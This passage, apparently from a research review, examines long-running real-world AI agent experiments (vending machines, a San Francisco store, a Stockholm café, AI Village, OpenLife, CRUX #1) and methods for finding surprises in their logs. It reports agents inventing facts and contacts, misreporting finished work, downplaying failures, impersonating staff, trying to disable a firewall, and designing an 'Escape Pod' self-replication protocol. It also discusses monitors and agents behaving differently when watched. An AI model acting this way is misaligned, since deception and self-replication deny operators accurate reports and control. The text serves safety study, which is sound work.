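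A simulator's author would probably have left out the tungsten cubes. One employee asked for a cube as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius began to offer "specialty metal items". It quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Another employee suggested taking pre-orders, and Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service.

Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, which other customers used to bargain down their own prices. It gave away a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount although 99% of its customers were staff, it agreed that this was a problem and said it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent Venmo account. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that sells online for $15. The offer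 may have been a joke, since Anthropic's staff had been trying to make the agent misbehave from the start, but Claudius could have found out by asking for the money first.

On March 31, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. It gave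 staff this explanation and went back to normal.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, but the simulated part of the experiment may have done so. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it, and it talked to customers on Slack although its instructions described email. Anthropic acknowledges that this setup was somewhat deceptive. If the mismatch confused Claudius, Project Vend's most famous surprise came from the simulated part of the experiment. A second run with an accurate description of the tools would help settle this.

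### Losses on paper

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of more than $14,000 to over 500 people, with no meaningful profit at any machine. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, started a "happy hour" with everything priced at $1 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It sold another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay with the credit he had just bought. When someone asked whether the shop could afford the orders, the agent estimated that they would cost about $493,000, against $40 in revenue, and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It eventually canceled the orders.

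Even when agents handle real money, a person therefore still has to approve the actions that could lose the most. Someone who copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went out because a human has to make the final purchase. Another agent emailed MIT to license algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget, but the email failed human review. The experimenters lost little by blocking these actions, because the agents had already shown what they would do. But they didn't get to see how the outside world would respond, which is the main advantage of a real setting over a simulated one.

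Delays in human responses can provoke surprising behavior. Andon Labs handled refunds by hand, and once its staff took a while to respond to refund requests. The agent acting as chief executive filled its reasoning with capitalized warnings of a nuclear "payment apocalypse" and created many practically meaningless notes and tasks. A simulated refund desk would probably have answered immediately unless its designer had thought to add a delay.

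### Andon Market

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on April 1, 2026. An agent called Luna ran it with $100,000, a corporate card and an instruction to turn a profit. Andon Labs' launch post, quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, describes how Luna set up the store. Within five minutes it had profiles on three job sites. It also uploaded the company's articles of incorporation to prove that the business existed. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Some job applicants did not realize they were talking to an AI.

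Luna first hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026), and had hired three people by August. Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay. Early in the run, Luna scheduled nobody for three days. Shop Association, relaying the New York Times, reports that the store had to close. Backlund told ABC7 New York that Luna then played down the mistake in its messages. This is the more useful finding for safety, because an owner relying on those messages would have underestimated the problem.

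Many of the later surprises came from the staff's ordinary requests. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which also draws on the New York Times, reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. Luna also posted one worker's salary in a public Slack channel. When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small pay advance, Luna offered to send the money by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account. Claudius had invented a Venmo account a year earlier, so the behavior was already known, but this time a worker was counting on the money.

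In August Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired someone, though Luna's part was smaller than the headlines implied. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policies and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended "parting ways", and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) quotes Andon Labs as writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us". The surprising behavior was Luna's months of inaction, and the firing is weak evidence of what Luna would have done alone.

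The run also used more than one model. Luna began on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but an Andon Labs post reproduced in Sakshi's *అందుకే.. ఏఐ ఎంత ఎదిగినా.. మనిషి అవసరమే!* says it was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the firing. The post also says that most models would have made the same decision. Andon Labs could check that by giving other models the same records and prompt.

#### The store's finances

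When the store was two weeks old, its agent expected to make a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely. They were right, and by mid-September about $60,000 of the $100,000 remained. A reporter from SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports revenue of around $20,000 and a similar bill for AI use. Luna was asking $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Entrepreneur reported a $62,000 loss by August, which does not fit these reports and may be the amount left rather than the amount lost.

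The store has cost more than the $40,000 drop in the balance. If the balance fell by that much while the store took in $20,000, about $60,000 went out. Five months of rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500, and AI use adds $20,000. That leaves only about $2,500 for wages, stock, painters and furniture, so Andon Labs must be paying some of the bills separately.

The store can be worth running for Andon Labs even if it loses money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to market the company. In September Andon Labs released Pion, an agent meant to run any business, so it benefits from attention to its shops. This doesn't make the incidents false, and several of them embarrass the company, but it gives Andon Labs a reason to publicize the amusing ones first. Readers cannot tell how many uneventful weeks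 passed between them.

### Whether a real setting convinces the agent

AI Village gives its agents real email accounts, websites and readers, but the agents increasingly wrote as if these were not real. Early in 2025, they sometimes mistook themselves for humans and planned to attend events in person. By the end of the year, Tekofsky reports, they more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reasoned that it was December 31, 2025 "in this simulation".

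This is evidence that agents in a real environment do not always believe it is real. Tekofsky gives no count of such remarks, and it is unclear whether the agents acted differently when they made them. A plausible cause is that models spend much of their training and testing in artificial environments, so it is reasonable for them to guess that they are in another one. Odd events would strengthen that suspicion, because a real customer asking a vending machine for a Cybertruck looks a lot like a scripted test.

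Customers at every Andon Labs location tried to fool its vending agents several times a day. The company calls this an effective way to crowdsource safety testing, but concedes that it may "sacrifice some realism". It says it may move to less hostile settings if models become aware of their unusual situation.

Believing that the world is simulated is also different from knowing that someone is watching. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, answers the objection that the shop only proves that people find AI interesting. Whatever prompted that reply, Luna had text in front of it that treated the store as a demonstration. It could believe that the rent, vendors and staff were real and still know that it was on display. Spending more on realism may weaken an agent's belief that it is in a simulation, but the experiment's fame strengthens its belief that it is being watched, which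 would affect an agent that behaves well only when watched.

A direct measurement would run the same model in a real shop and in a simulated copy of it, with fresh memory each time. Reviewers would count how often the agent's reasoning mentions a test, then check whether the agent behaves differently in the runs where it does. The count alone is not enough, because an agent can suspect a test without writing it down, or write "simulation" out of habit and still act exactly as it would have otherwise.

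Etailment reports that Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models earned more. Luna, by contrast, was gentle with its staff. This might be because its workers were real, or because its model is gentler in every setting, so the comparison cannot show whether real consequences change an agent's behavior.

### Telling the agent that it is being tested

In CRUX #1, Kapoor and colleagues told the agent about the evaluation. They weighed the risk that disclosure would distort its behavior against the risk that a capable agent would work out the truth from clues and change its behavior anyway, in ways they didn't expect. The researchers judged that concealment is becoming impractical. They also publish their evaluations, so a future agent could come across a description of the experiment while doing something else.

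Disclosure also let the experimenters tell the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely hand over tasks such as CAPTCHAs. Otherwise, the agent might have avoided asking for help it needed, and its score would have understated its ability.

Telling an agent about a capability test does not undermine a success, but it makes a failure harder to interpret, because the agent could have held back on purpose. Telling it about an alignment test gives it a special reason to behave well, so good behavior afterwards is weak evidence that it is aligned.

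Bad behavior still counts when the agent has been told about the evaluation. The CRUX #1 agent knew this and still invented a phone number. In an experiment that looks for surprises, disclosure mainly hides the behaviors that an agent would suppress in front of an evaluator, and those matter most for safety. Mistakes such as Luna's empty schedule would probably still happen.

By contrast, Andon Labs gave its vending agents a tool for private notes, told them that nobody else could read the notes, and then read them. This can catch an agent that behaves differently in private, but only while the agent believes the claim. Andon Labs described the trick in a public report, so Kapoor and colleagues' point about publication applies, and a later model may have already learned that the notes are read.

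### Whose stakes they are

When the business does badly, operators lose money, and customers and workers can lose orders or shifts. It is much less clear that the agent has anything at stake, since a loss does not alter the model's weights and the agent has no use for a profit of its own. According to Luna's post, the business "fails fast" if the agent cannot do the actual work, but Entrepreneur reports that Andon Labs plans to run the store for the full three years, so even a long run of losses may not end it.

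Stakes can affect an agent through the text it reads. A low balance limits its next order, for example, and an angry message changes its next reply. Andon Labs found that reminding a vending agent of its profit goal effectively countered customers' demands. This suggests the goal lost influence when nobody mentioned it, even though the money was real throughout.

Andon Labs once threatened an agent more directly. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and made up a name and technical details for it when Backlund asked. He told the agent that lying could lead to heavier monitoring, a replacement model or a permanent shutdown. The agent offered to stop using the tool but never admitted that it did not exist. The threat changed what the agent promised to do without making it more honest, but this was one conversation, and the agent may have treated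 the threat as another complaint to smooth over.

### How large the stake should be

A test with real money can be inexpensive. In Project Vend, the agent Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3 next to an employee refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and it did not change course when a customer pointed this out. Almost any team could repeat the test, since a few cases of soda cost less than $100. It would fail with play money, because customers who pay in tokens lose nothing by choosing the machine. Customers who spend their own $3 have a good reason to take the free drink instead, so the agent has to notice the refrigerator, which nobody put in its price list.

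Andon Market also needs someone to unlock the door before it can sell a can of soda. Luna approved time off that left the store without staff, and on those days it couldn't sell anything. A budget of $100,000 therefore adds a landlord, employment law, and people who depend on the agent and whom the agent depends on. It also keeps them involved long enough that a lenient decision in May can cause trouble in August. This makes it possible to observe behavior that a $100 shop cannot show, such as how an agent handles a worker who is late 17 times.

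A cheap shop with one part-time helper could have produced two of the store's other results without the larger sum. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then listed them as merchandise. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up.

People also intervene more when the stakes are larger. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs still approves significant purchases, although Petersson said that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease. According to etailment, the company also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labor law unless the workers checked for compliance themselves. Workers make up for Luna's shortcomings in other ways too, and one clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Each correction is reasonable, but it prevents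 researchers from seeing what the agent's decision would have led to. Researchers can let an agent go bankrupt in a $100 shop, which makes it the better place to study bad purchases and prices. The larger budget is worth paying for to study how an agent treats people who work for it.

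## Long duration and persistent memory

In a long run, older material drops out of an agent's context window, so the agent has to rely on persistent memory, the notes or files it carries between sessions, for a record of its past behavior. Much of the behavior that appears only in long runs comes from differences between what happened and what the notes contain.

An agent might click the wrong spot, see nothing happen, and write in its notes that the button is broken. The next session starts with that note but without the screenshot showing where the agent clicked, so the agent treats the broken button as a fact. It takes the next failed click as further proof and writes that down too. Its later decisions then rest on the original error, although each step was reasonable given the text the model received.

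An agent can also lose facts. If it orders napkins and the order leaves the context window before the agent records it, the agent will make its next decision about napkins as if it had never ordered any. Habits become fixed because some decisions prevent the agent from learning that they were wrong. A shop agent that drops a product after a slow week will see no more sales of that product, so it gets no evidence for bringing it back.

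A longer run is also more likely to include rare outside events, such as a platform banning an account. If an event happens at random about once every 60 days, a two-week run has a 21% chance of including it and a twelve-week run has a 75% chance. Six separate two-week runs would together also have a 75% chance, so rare events alone don't justify a long run. Long runs are needed for behaviors that depend on what the agent has already done and written down.

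### The trapped agent

The best-known example began on June 26, 2025, when AI Village's agents competed to run the most profitable merchandise store. In *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, the agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro recounts the contest, with corrections from the Village's human editors. The agent blamed Firefox's password manager for blocking a sign-up form, then reported an unresponsive "Publish" button, a drawing program that kept opening and a folder it couldn't reach. According to the editors, the agent had caused most of these problems itself by misclicking and filling in fields incorrectly. Its command-line tool did have one real fault, which may have made the imaginary ones more convincing.

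The agent emailed the Village's help address but ignored the reply. On July 9 it published its plea for help on Telegraph, a site for anonymous posts. By the editors' dates, its store had by then been online for about six days. Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes a passage of the plea in which the agent blamed "a fundamentally broken environment" rather than a lack of strategy or effort. On July 10 an administrator found that the agent had been misusing the tool that locates buttons on the screen, and restarted its computer. After the restart, the agent uploaded its T-shirt and made four sales, for a profit of $22.

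Outside help didn't fully correct the agent's version of events. In its later account, the agent still described most of the faults as real and claimed that only one day had remained when the administrators stepped in, although there were six. The shirt's design also went back to a false premise from the second day, when viewers invented a surge in demand for Japanese bears and the agent stayed with bears.

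### The relapse and path dependence

A year later, the same copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro developed a more elaborate belief. In June 2026 it was supposed to play a text adventure, but in one week it recorded "systemic hostile attacks" on its computer 58 times, according to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), which has a summary written by a Claude model. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes the "Hostile Environment Manifesto", in which the agent claimed "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary. The agent then tried to install Hyphanet, a censorship-resistant network, to publish the manifesto.

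On June 22 the operators asked all the other agents to help. Gemini searched the web for a tool to control its firewall, and the search worked normally. Gemini concluded that it had bypassed the blockade and that the adversary filtered searches by keyword. It believed in the blockade so strongly that it treated evidence against it as support. Gemini also tried to dismantle the firewall, so a false note in memory could have led it to remove a real protection.

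The other agents persuaded Gemini to run a basic connection test and a simulated software installation. Both succeeded, and Gemini withdrew its claim. It had tried neither test during the weeks it was documenting the blockade. AI Village counts nine minutes from the start of the intervention to the breakthrough, while according to the model-written summary, the tests came about an hour after the operators' message.

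The correction was still in the agent's memory a week later, but the agent now blamed bugs and was no better at its goals. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile that another Claude model updated in November 2026, the retraction "didn't hold for long". The agent twice panicked that its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread a list. The evidence disproved one story, but the agent still blamed its tools before checking its own actions.

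This history may be an example of path dependence, where an identical agent with different earlier experiences would behave differently. The Village has only one copy of each model, so it can't confirm this. The milder habit of blaming the system probably comes from the model, since other Gemini agents share it, but the adversary and the manifesto look more like products of accumulated notes. To check, operators could give several fresh copies the same website, add the old memory file to half of them, and see which ones start to blame the system.

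### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in April 2026 with an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge. The operators told Mona to make a profit, be friendly and work out the operating details itself. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Star, reports that by mid-May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left from a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the spending was on setup. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) gives a larger starting budget of 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, of which 18,486 kronor remained in June.

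Mona, the AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a tiny café, ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. It also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the bakeries' deadlines and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the likely cause was Mona's limited context window. Once earlier orders leave the window, she said, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past".

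This explanation fits the repeated orders better than the strange ones. Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones spoiled too quickly, according to the Andon Labs post that Willison quotes. Mona remembered the problem but chose a bad solution, since the tomatoes were meant for fresh sandwiches. Operators could test the explanation by including a list of recent orders in every prompt. If the repeated orders stopped and the strange ones continued, the two kinds of mistake would have different causes.

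The Tico Times' *Sweden experiments with a cafe run entirely by AI* (2026) reports that Mona also forgot a barista's vacation requests. By June, Mona had booked a 150-person event without telling the staff.

The operators had by then moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the business. Barista Kajetan Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that Mona used to be flexible and unhurried. It now checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. The reporter asked for a bun, but there were none because Mona hadn't ordered any.

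In November the only food left at the café was a wrapped chocolate ball that kept at room temperature. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer, after some went unsold. A barista described groups who arrived at lunchtime, asked for food and left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that Mona's token costs, the charges for using its model, often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

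The decision could have persisted because it met its goal of avoiding waste. With the display empty, there were also no sales figures to show the demand for buns, which a small trial order would have provided. Andon Labs had upgraded Mona to a newer OpenAI model by November, so the habit may have continued after a change of model, though the order of events is unclear from Kenh14's account.

### OpenLife

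*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that had no assigned task except to keep themselves running. The researchers built them on OpenClaw and observed them for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, which every model call reduced, and running out counted as death. None earned enough to continue, so from May 9 the researchers provided a basic income of $15 a day.

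OpenLife splits an agent's experience into short statements and links them in a graph, using a language model to judge how strongly two statements are related. Background programs condense the graph into a policy and a self-description, which the agent reads each time it wakes. After ten weeks, the main part of one agent's graph had 2,690 statements and entities. In a small test with twelve questions, searching the graph used 721 input tokens per question, while giving the model an index of the whole memory used 20,226. Answers from the graph search were slightly more relevant but less comprehensive. The difference in tokens grows over a run because the index gets longer while the graph search can stay the same size.

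Several behaviors depended on this accumulated history. An agent called sami spent weeks writing essays, compiled them into a book around day 79, and sold a copy to a stranger for $5 on day 85. A two-week run could not have included that sale, because the essays would not have existed yet. Another agent, liv, accepted a software access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began recording how much they trusted each contact. They also designed an "Escape Pod" protocol, which required the group to confirm that an agent's host machine had died before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere.

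The Escape Pod deserves attention from safety researchers, but the operators had encouraged such ideas. In late April they removed OpenClaw's instruction against pursuing self-preservation and replication, and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate emergent behavior from the effects of the new framing. They report no attempts to bypass containment, but caution that a contained deployment does not guarantee safety.

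The same problem affects their finding that agents became more spontaneous over time. They count a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the preceding 15 minutes. Spontaneous activity rose steeply after the prompt changed, and its share of all messages stayed high when the income cap reduced their total number. But a drop in messages would raise that share by itself, because each message would be less likely to come within 15 minutes of the previous one.

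The evidence that the agents grew apart is somewhat stronger. A statistical comparison of the agents' unprompted text showed almost no separation in early April and clear separation by mid-May. The six agents ran on four different models, which could account for some of the difference. Comparing sami with uro, which both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, would show how much came from memory and experience alone.

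### Newer models

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so its behavior in late 2026 reveals little about current models. Even its direct successor showed no such distress. In the June 2026 rescue, the newer agents disputed the adversary story, whereas a year earlier every agent in the Village had accepted o3's invented contact list. The operators had made it easier to dispute the story by announcing that Gemini was struggling and asking the other agents to stick to what they thought was real.

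Agents still forgot things and got stuck in habits in 2026. The café had both problems after it moved to newer OpenAI models, although it is only one business, and a better record of orders might fix the forgetting without changing the model. Repetition also continued in the Village, where DeepSeek-V3.2 offered Gemini educational games about forty times during the rescue, even after other agents had asked it to stop.

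It is too early to say that the newest models avoid a collapse like Gemini's. In the Village's November records, GPT-6 Astra orders Gemini 2.5 Pro to stop approving work that nobody had assigned to it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had been active for 2,038 hours by then, and Astra had joined much later. A fair comparison would use each agent's behavior after the same number of active hours.

### Whether surprises thin out

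Tekofsky reports that late-2025 agents often become less effective once the most obvious tasks are done. That finding is about achievement, though, and agents that have run out of obvious tasks might start to do stranger things. No project has published a count of distinct surprises against running time, so the evidence on whether longer runs produce more surprises has to come from individual histories.

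Gemini 2.5 Pro's history suggests that surprises become rarer the longer an agent pursues the same goal. In October 2026 it extended a serial from chapter 123 to chapter 567 in about three days, then wrote more than 4,400 poems by November 6. It rewrote one of them at least 23 times. The poems after the first few hundred probably taught reviewers little.

New behavior appeared when the agent's circumstances changed. When a message suggested that its model might really be retired, Gemini wrote a serene farewell, then a grateful note when the news proved false. In a new role with strict rules about approvals, it announced that it had permission to publish, although the command was meant for someone else. Some of this was its old carelessness, which the new setting made more serious.

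The café produced many surprises in its first two weeks, including emails to city regulators in which Mona impersonated two employees. Press attention also peaked then, so the apparent decline afterward may partly reflect what reporters covered. The disappearance of fresh food took months to become visible, but it is more informative than another odd order because it shows an agent sticking to a decision while customers walk out.

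Long runs are therefore most useful when decisions have slow consequences, as they do with staff, reputation and memory. Otherwise, operators can keep the agent's memory and change its goal, as the Village does every few weeks. They can still miss slow failures if they change the goal too often, and even Emergence World's GPT-5-mini town took up to a week to die out.

### What length costs

The longer a run lasts, the more likely the operators are to change it. OpenLife had four major system changes in twelve weeks, some at the agents' request. Masumori and colleagues consider this part of their method, because they study how agents and their surroundings shape each other. But each change adds another possible cause of any surprising behavior. Replacing a model makes causes especially hard to separate, because the new model inherits notes and commitments it did not produce. Mona's stricter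 stock checks might come from GPT-5.5, the losses it inherited, or both.

AI Village avoids that problem by keeping Gemini 2.5 Pro in place while adding newer agents beside it. This works only as long as the developer still offers the old model, and the internet still changes. By June 2026 GitHub had banned some of the agents' accounts, so those agents had lost a tool they once relied on. A drop in their output after that date would not show that they had become worse.

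A long run produces more than a reviewer can practically read. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had taken 358,414 actions on its computer by November. At five seconds per action, reviewing them would take about 500 hours, or more than twelve weeks of full-time work. Reviewing two weeks of the same agent's activity would take a few days.

A longer run can also do more harm to the people around the agent. Mona messaged its baristas outside working hours for weeks, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces. The café's starting money was nearly gone by June, which might have ended the experiment, but the café stayed open, presumably because Andon Labs covered the losses. The extra months showed what Mona did about fresh food, but they also kept two baristas working for a manager that forgot their requests. Operators who plan to subsidize a run should decide beforehand which failures toward staff or customers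 will end it, since running low on money will no longer do so.

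## Finding surprises in the logs and tracing their causes

An experiment yields only the surprises that reviewers find, and an operator needs to know a surprise's cause to decide what to change. If the CRUX #1 agent made up its phone number because of its instructions, the operator should rewrite them. If the model tends to invent missing facts whatever its instructions, rewriting them will achieve little, and a person should check each form before the agent submits it.

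### What casual watching misses

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that the team had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours without noticing any agent state in its reasoning that it would lie and then do so. The team later reviewed 109,000 reasoning summaries and found 64 such cases. Tekofsky reports that the agents gave fake web addresses or described actions they had never taken. Some cases may date from after the first post, but the contrast suggests that people who watch agents casually miss rare behavior.

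The 64 cases cover only one narrow kind of falsehood. Most of the Claude agents' roughly 300 outreach emails contained false claims, but the team found no stated intent to lie in the agents' reasoning about them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up user numbers for a puzzle game, its reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". A search for stated intent would have missed that line. The summaries may also have omitted statements that were in the full reasoning.

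Comparing an agent's claims with independent records can catch falsehoods that its reasoning does not reveal. In the Village, o3 once reported that a public vote on whether it should remain leader had gone in its favor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the votes and found that 9 of 13 were against o3. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents report tasks as finished when the computer's state showed they weren't. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem in a survival game by scoring agents from the game server's records and regular snapshots, never from the agents' claims. An open-world operator can do the same with a bank balance or a mailbox. However, no server records whether a charity uses an agent's website, so someone has to ask the charity.

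### Scanners

A scanner is any automated method for finding patterns in logs. Some search for fixed words, while others give the log to a language model with a question about it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers define their purpose, organize the logs, read some by hand, narrow the question, build a scanner, check it against human judgments and only then use the results.

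In one example, agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of security challenges. Reading a few logs by hand showed that some agents had refused to take key steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. The researchers then used a language model as a scanner to sort each log into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. At first the scanner sometimes continued the security task instead of grading the log, so they made its role clearer in the prompt. It eventually matched the human labels 99% of the time. Comparing the two sets of labels also revealed agents that had given up by claiming that a challenge was unsolvable, which the researchers added to their definition of an indirect refusal.

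A scanner that is 99% accurate on common behavior can still produce mostly false alarms on rare behavior. If a scanner had caught all 64 cases in the Village's 109,000 summaries and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would have produced about 1,150 flags, of which only one in 18 was real. A person could check them in about 19 hours at a minute each, so the false alarms are manageable. Missed cases are worse because nobody knows to look for them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* therefore recommends that a search for rare, dangerous acts, such as deleting a database, should mainly aim to avoid missing any.

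Measuring what a scanner misses is harder. If a reviewer read 300 randomly chosen summaries the scanner had not flagged and found nothing, the share of missed cases could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,100 cases in the full set. It is more efficient to plant invented cases in a copy of the logs and count how many the scanner finds. Dubois and colleagues suggest using made-up examples for categories that rarely occur. But this tests the scanner only on behavior someone has already thought of.

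Nobody can list surprises in advance, so a scanner needs a broad question to find them. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category, with an explanation for each log placed in it. They also suggest reading runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps and logs on which scanners disagree. Another broad question is whether each fact that an agent sends to an outsider appears anywhere in the material it had received. A scanner using this question would have flagged the invented phone number, the made-up email addresses and the false claims about charities, which don't resemble one another on the surface. It would also flag some harmless guesses and miss false statements that the agent had copied from another agent.

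Language models used as scanners overlook things in the middle of long texts, sometimes report content that isn't there, and can favor text from models similar to themselves. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long logs into pieces and making the scanner cite the lines that support its answer. Using a scanner from a different developer than the agent should reduce the favoritism. But splitting a log can hide gradual changes. The Claude agents' emails about the puzzle game mostly started out accurate and became inaccurate after five to ten messages. A scanner that saw one email at a time could not detect that change.

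Requiring citations doesn't prevent every false alarm either. DeepSeek's false accusation in the Village's egg game was about real lines of GPT-5's code, so it could have cited them.

### CRUX #1 and live monitoring

CRUX #1 is a useful test of log reading because hardly anything went visibly wrong. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a virtual Mac with administrator rights and Apple, GitHub and Gmail accounts. They asked for a simple app because they wanted to test whether an agent could get through Apple's certificates, forms and review. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and completed the forms. When commands stalled because the Mac was waiting for someone to approve a dialog, the agent took screenshots and clicked the dialog itself. Apple approved the app, although its sound switch does nothing and its App Store images have formatting errors.

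The team's daily checks were meant mainly to catch silent stalls and missed the invented phone number. It showed up only in the logs, which recorded all of the agent's actions, reasoning and screenshots. Two earlier practice runs could not have revealed how the agent would handle the form, because they stopped before the submission process to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend a monitor, a second agent that reads the first agent's actions as they happen and flags anything odd. CRUX #1 already had a helper agent that verified outputs and woke the main agent every five minutes, but the phone number still went undetected. A monitor probably needs a more specific job, such as tracing the source of each fact the agent sends out.

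A live monitor's main advantage is that it can act before the consequences spread. It could have flagged the Village's first email to an invented address, long before the agents reached 300. It can also save a copy of the agent's state when something odd happens, which makes the cause easier to investigate later. But if it stops the agent at every oddity, researchers can't see what would have happened next. A sensible monitor would hold messages to outsiders and let other odd behavior continue while it saves the state. It would still have trouble catching slow failures like the Stockholm café's empty display, because no single day's decision looked alarming.

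### The intervention record

An intervention record is a dated list of every intervention during a run. Kapoor and colleagues describe the five interventions in CRUX #1 as follows. The first three rows cover four of them, presumably because a person had to respond to Apple's security dialogs twice.

| What happened | What people did | Did it count against the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenClaw software crashed | Restarted it by hand | No, an infrastructure fault |
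| Apple blocked simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as two-factor login | Handled the dialogs | No, Apple's policy |
| The app was ready for public release | Gave the required approval | No, Apple's policy |
| The agent could not find login details it had already received | Suggested reusing them and completing the two-factor login | Yes, the one avoidable intervention |

The last row shows why a record should include the exact words people used. The agent didn't follow the suggestion. It searched its memory, found a software key in a hidden folder and used it to check on the review without logging in. If the record contained only "helped with login", readers would credit the team with a solution that the agent found.

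The order of events also matters. Kapoor and colleagues write that the agent had asked for the login details before it invented the phone number, but also that the key let it resume monitoring Apple's review, which would normally begin after the agent submitted the form. If the request came first, the team's reply might have made the agent less willing to ask again; otherwise, the reply cannot have influenced the phone number. Outsiders should be able to determine the order from the published logs.

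A useful record also includes changes that operators might not think of as help, such as a new model, an edited prompt or a repaired tool. Without these entries, readers can't tell which later behavior the agent arrived at by itself. Andon Labs' account of the first firing at its San Francisco store would have been much more misleading if it had omitted that the company prompted Luna to review the worker's record.

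### Rival explanations

Kapoor and colleagues' suspicion that their own instructions encouraged the agent to invent the number is plausible, but there are several other possible causes.

| Possible cause | How it could explain the phone number | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model tends to invent missing facts | Give other models the same form |
| Prompt | The instructions discouraged requests for help | Change only those instructions |
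| Memory | The agent's notes treated asking for help as a failure | Start with an empty memory |
| Other agents | The helper agent raised no objection | Remove the helper |
| Human help | An earlier reply discouraged the agent, or the team supplied accounts but no phone number | Remove the reply, or supply a number |
| Chance | The agent would usually have asked | Repeat the step without changing anything |

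Some evidence supports the model explanation. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools, incomplete information and files that could not be downloaded. All of the agents concealed problems to some degree. They often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without mentioning it, and several created a false file. An agent that does this when a download fails might well do the same when it lacks a phone number, whatever its instructions say about asking for help.

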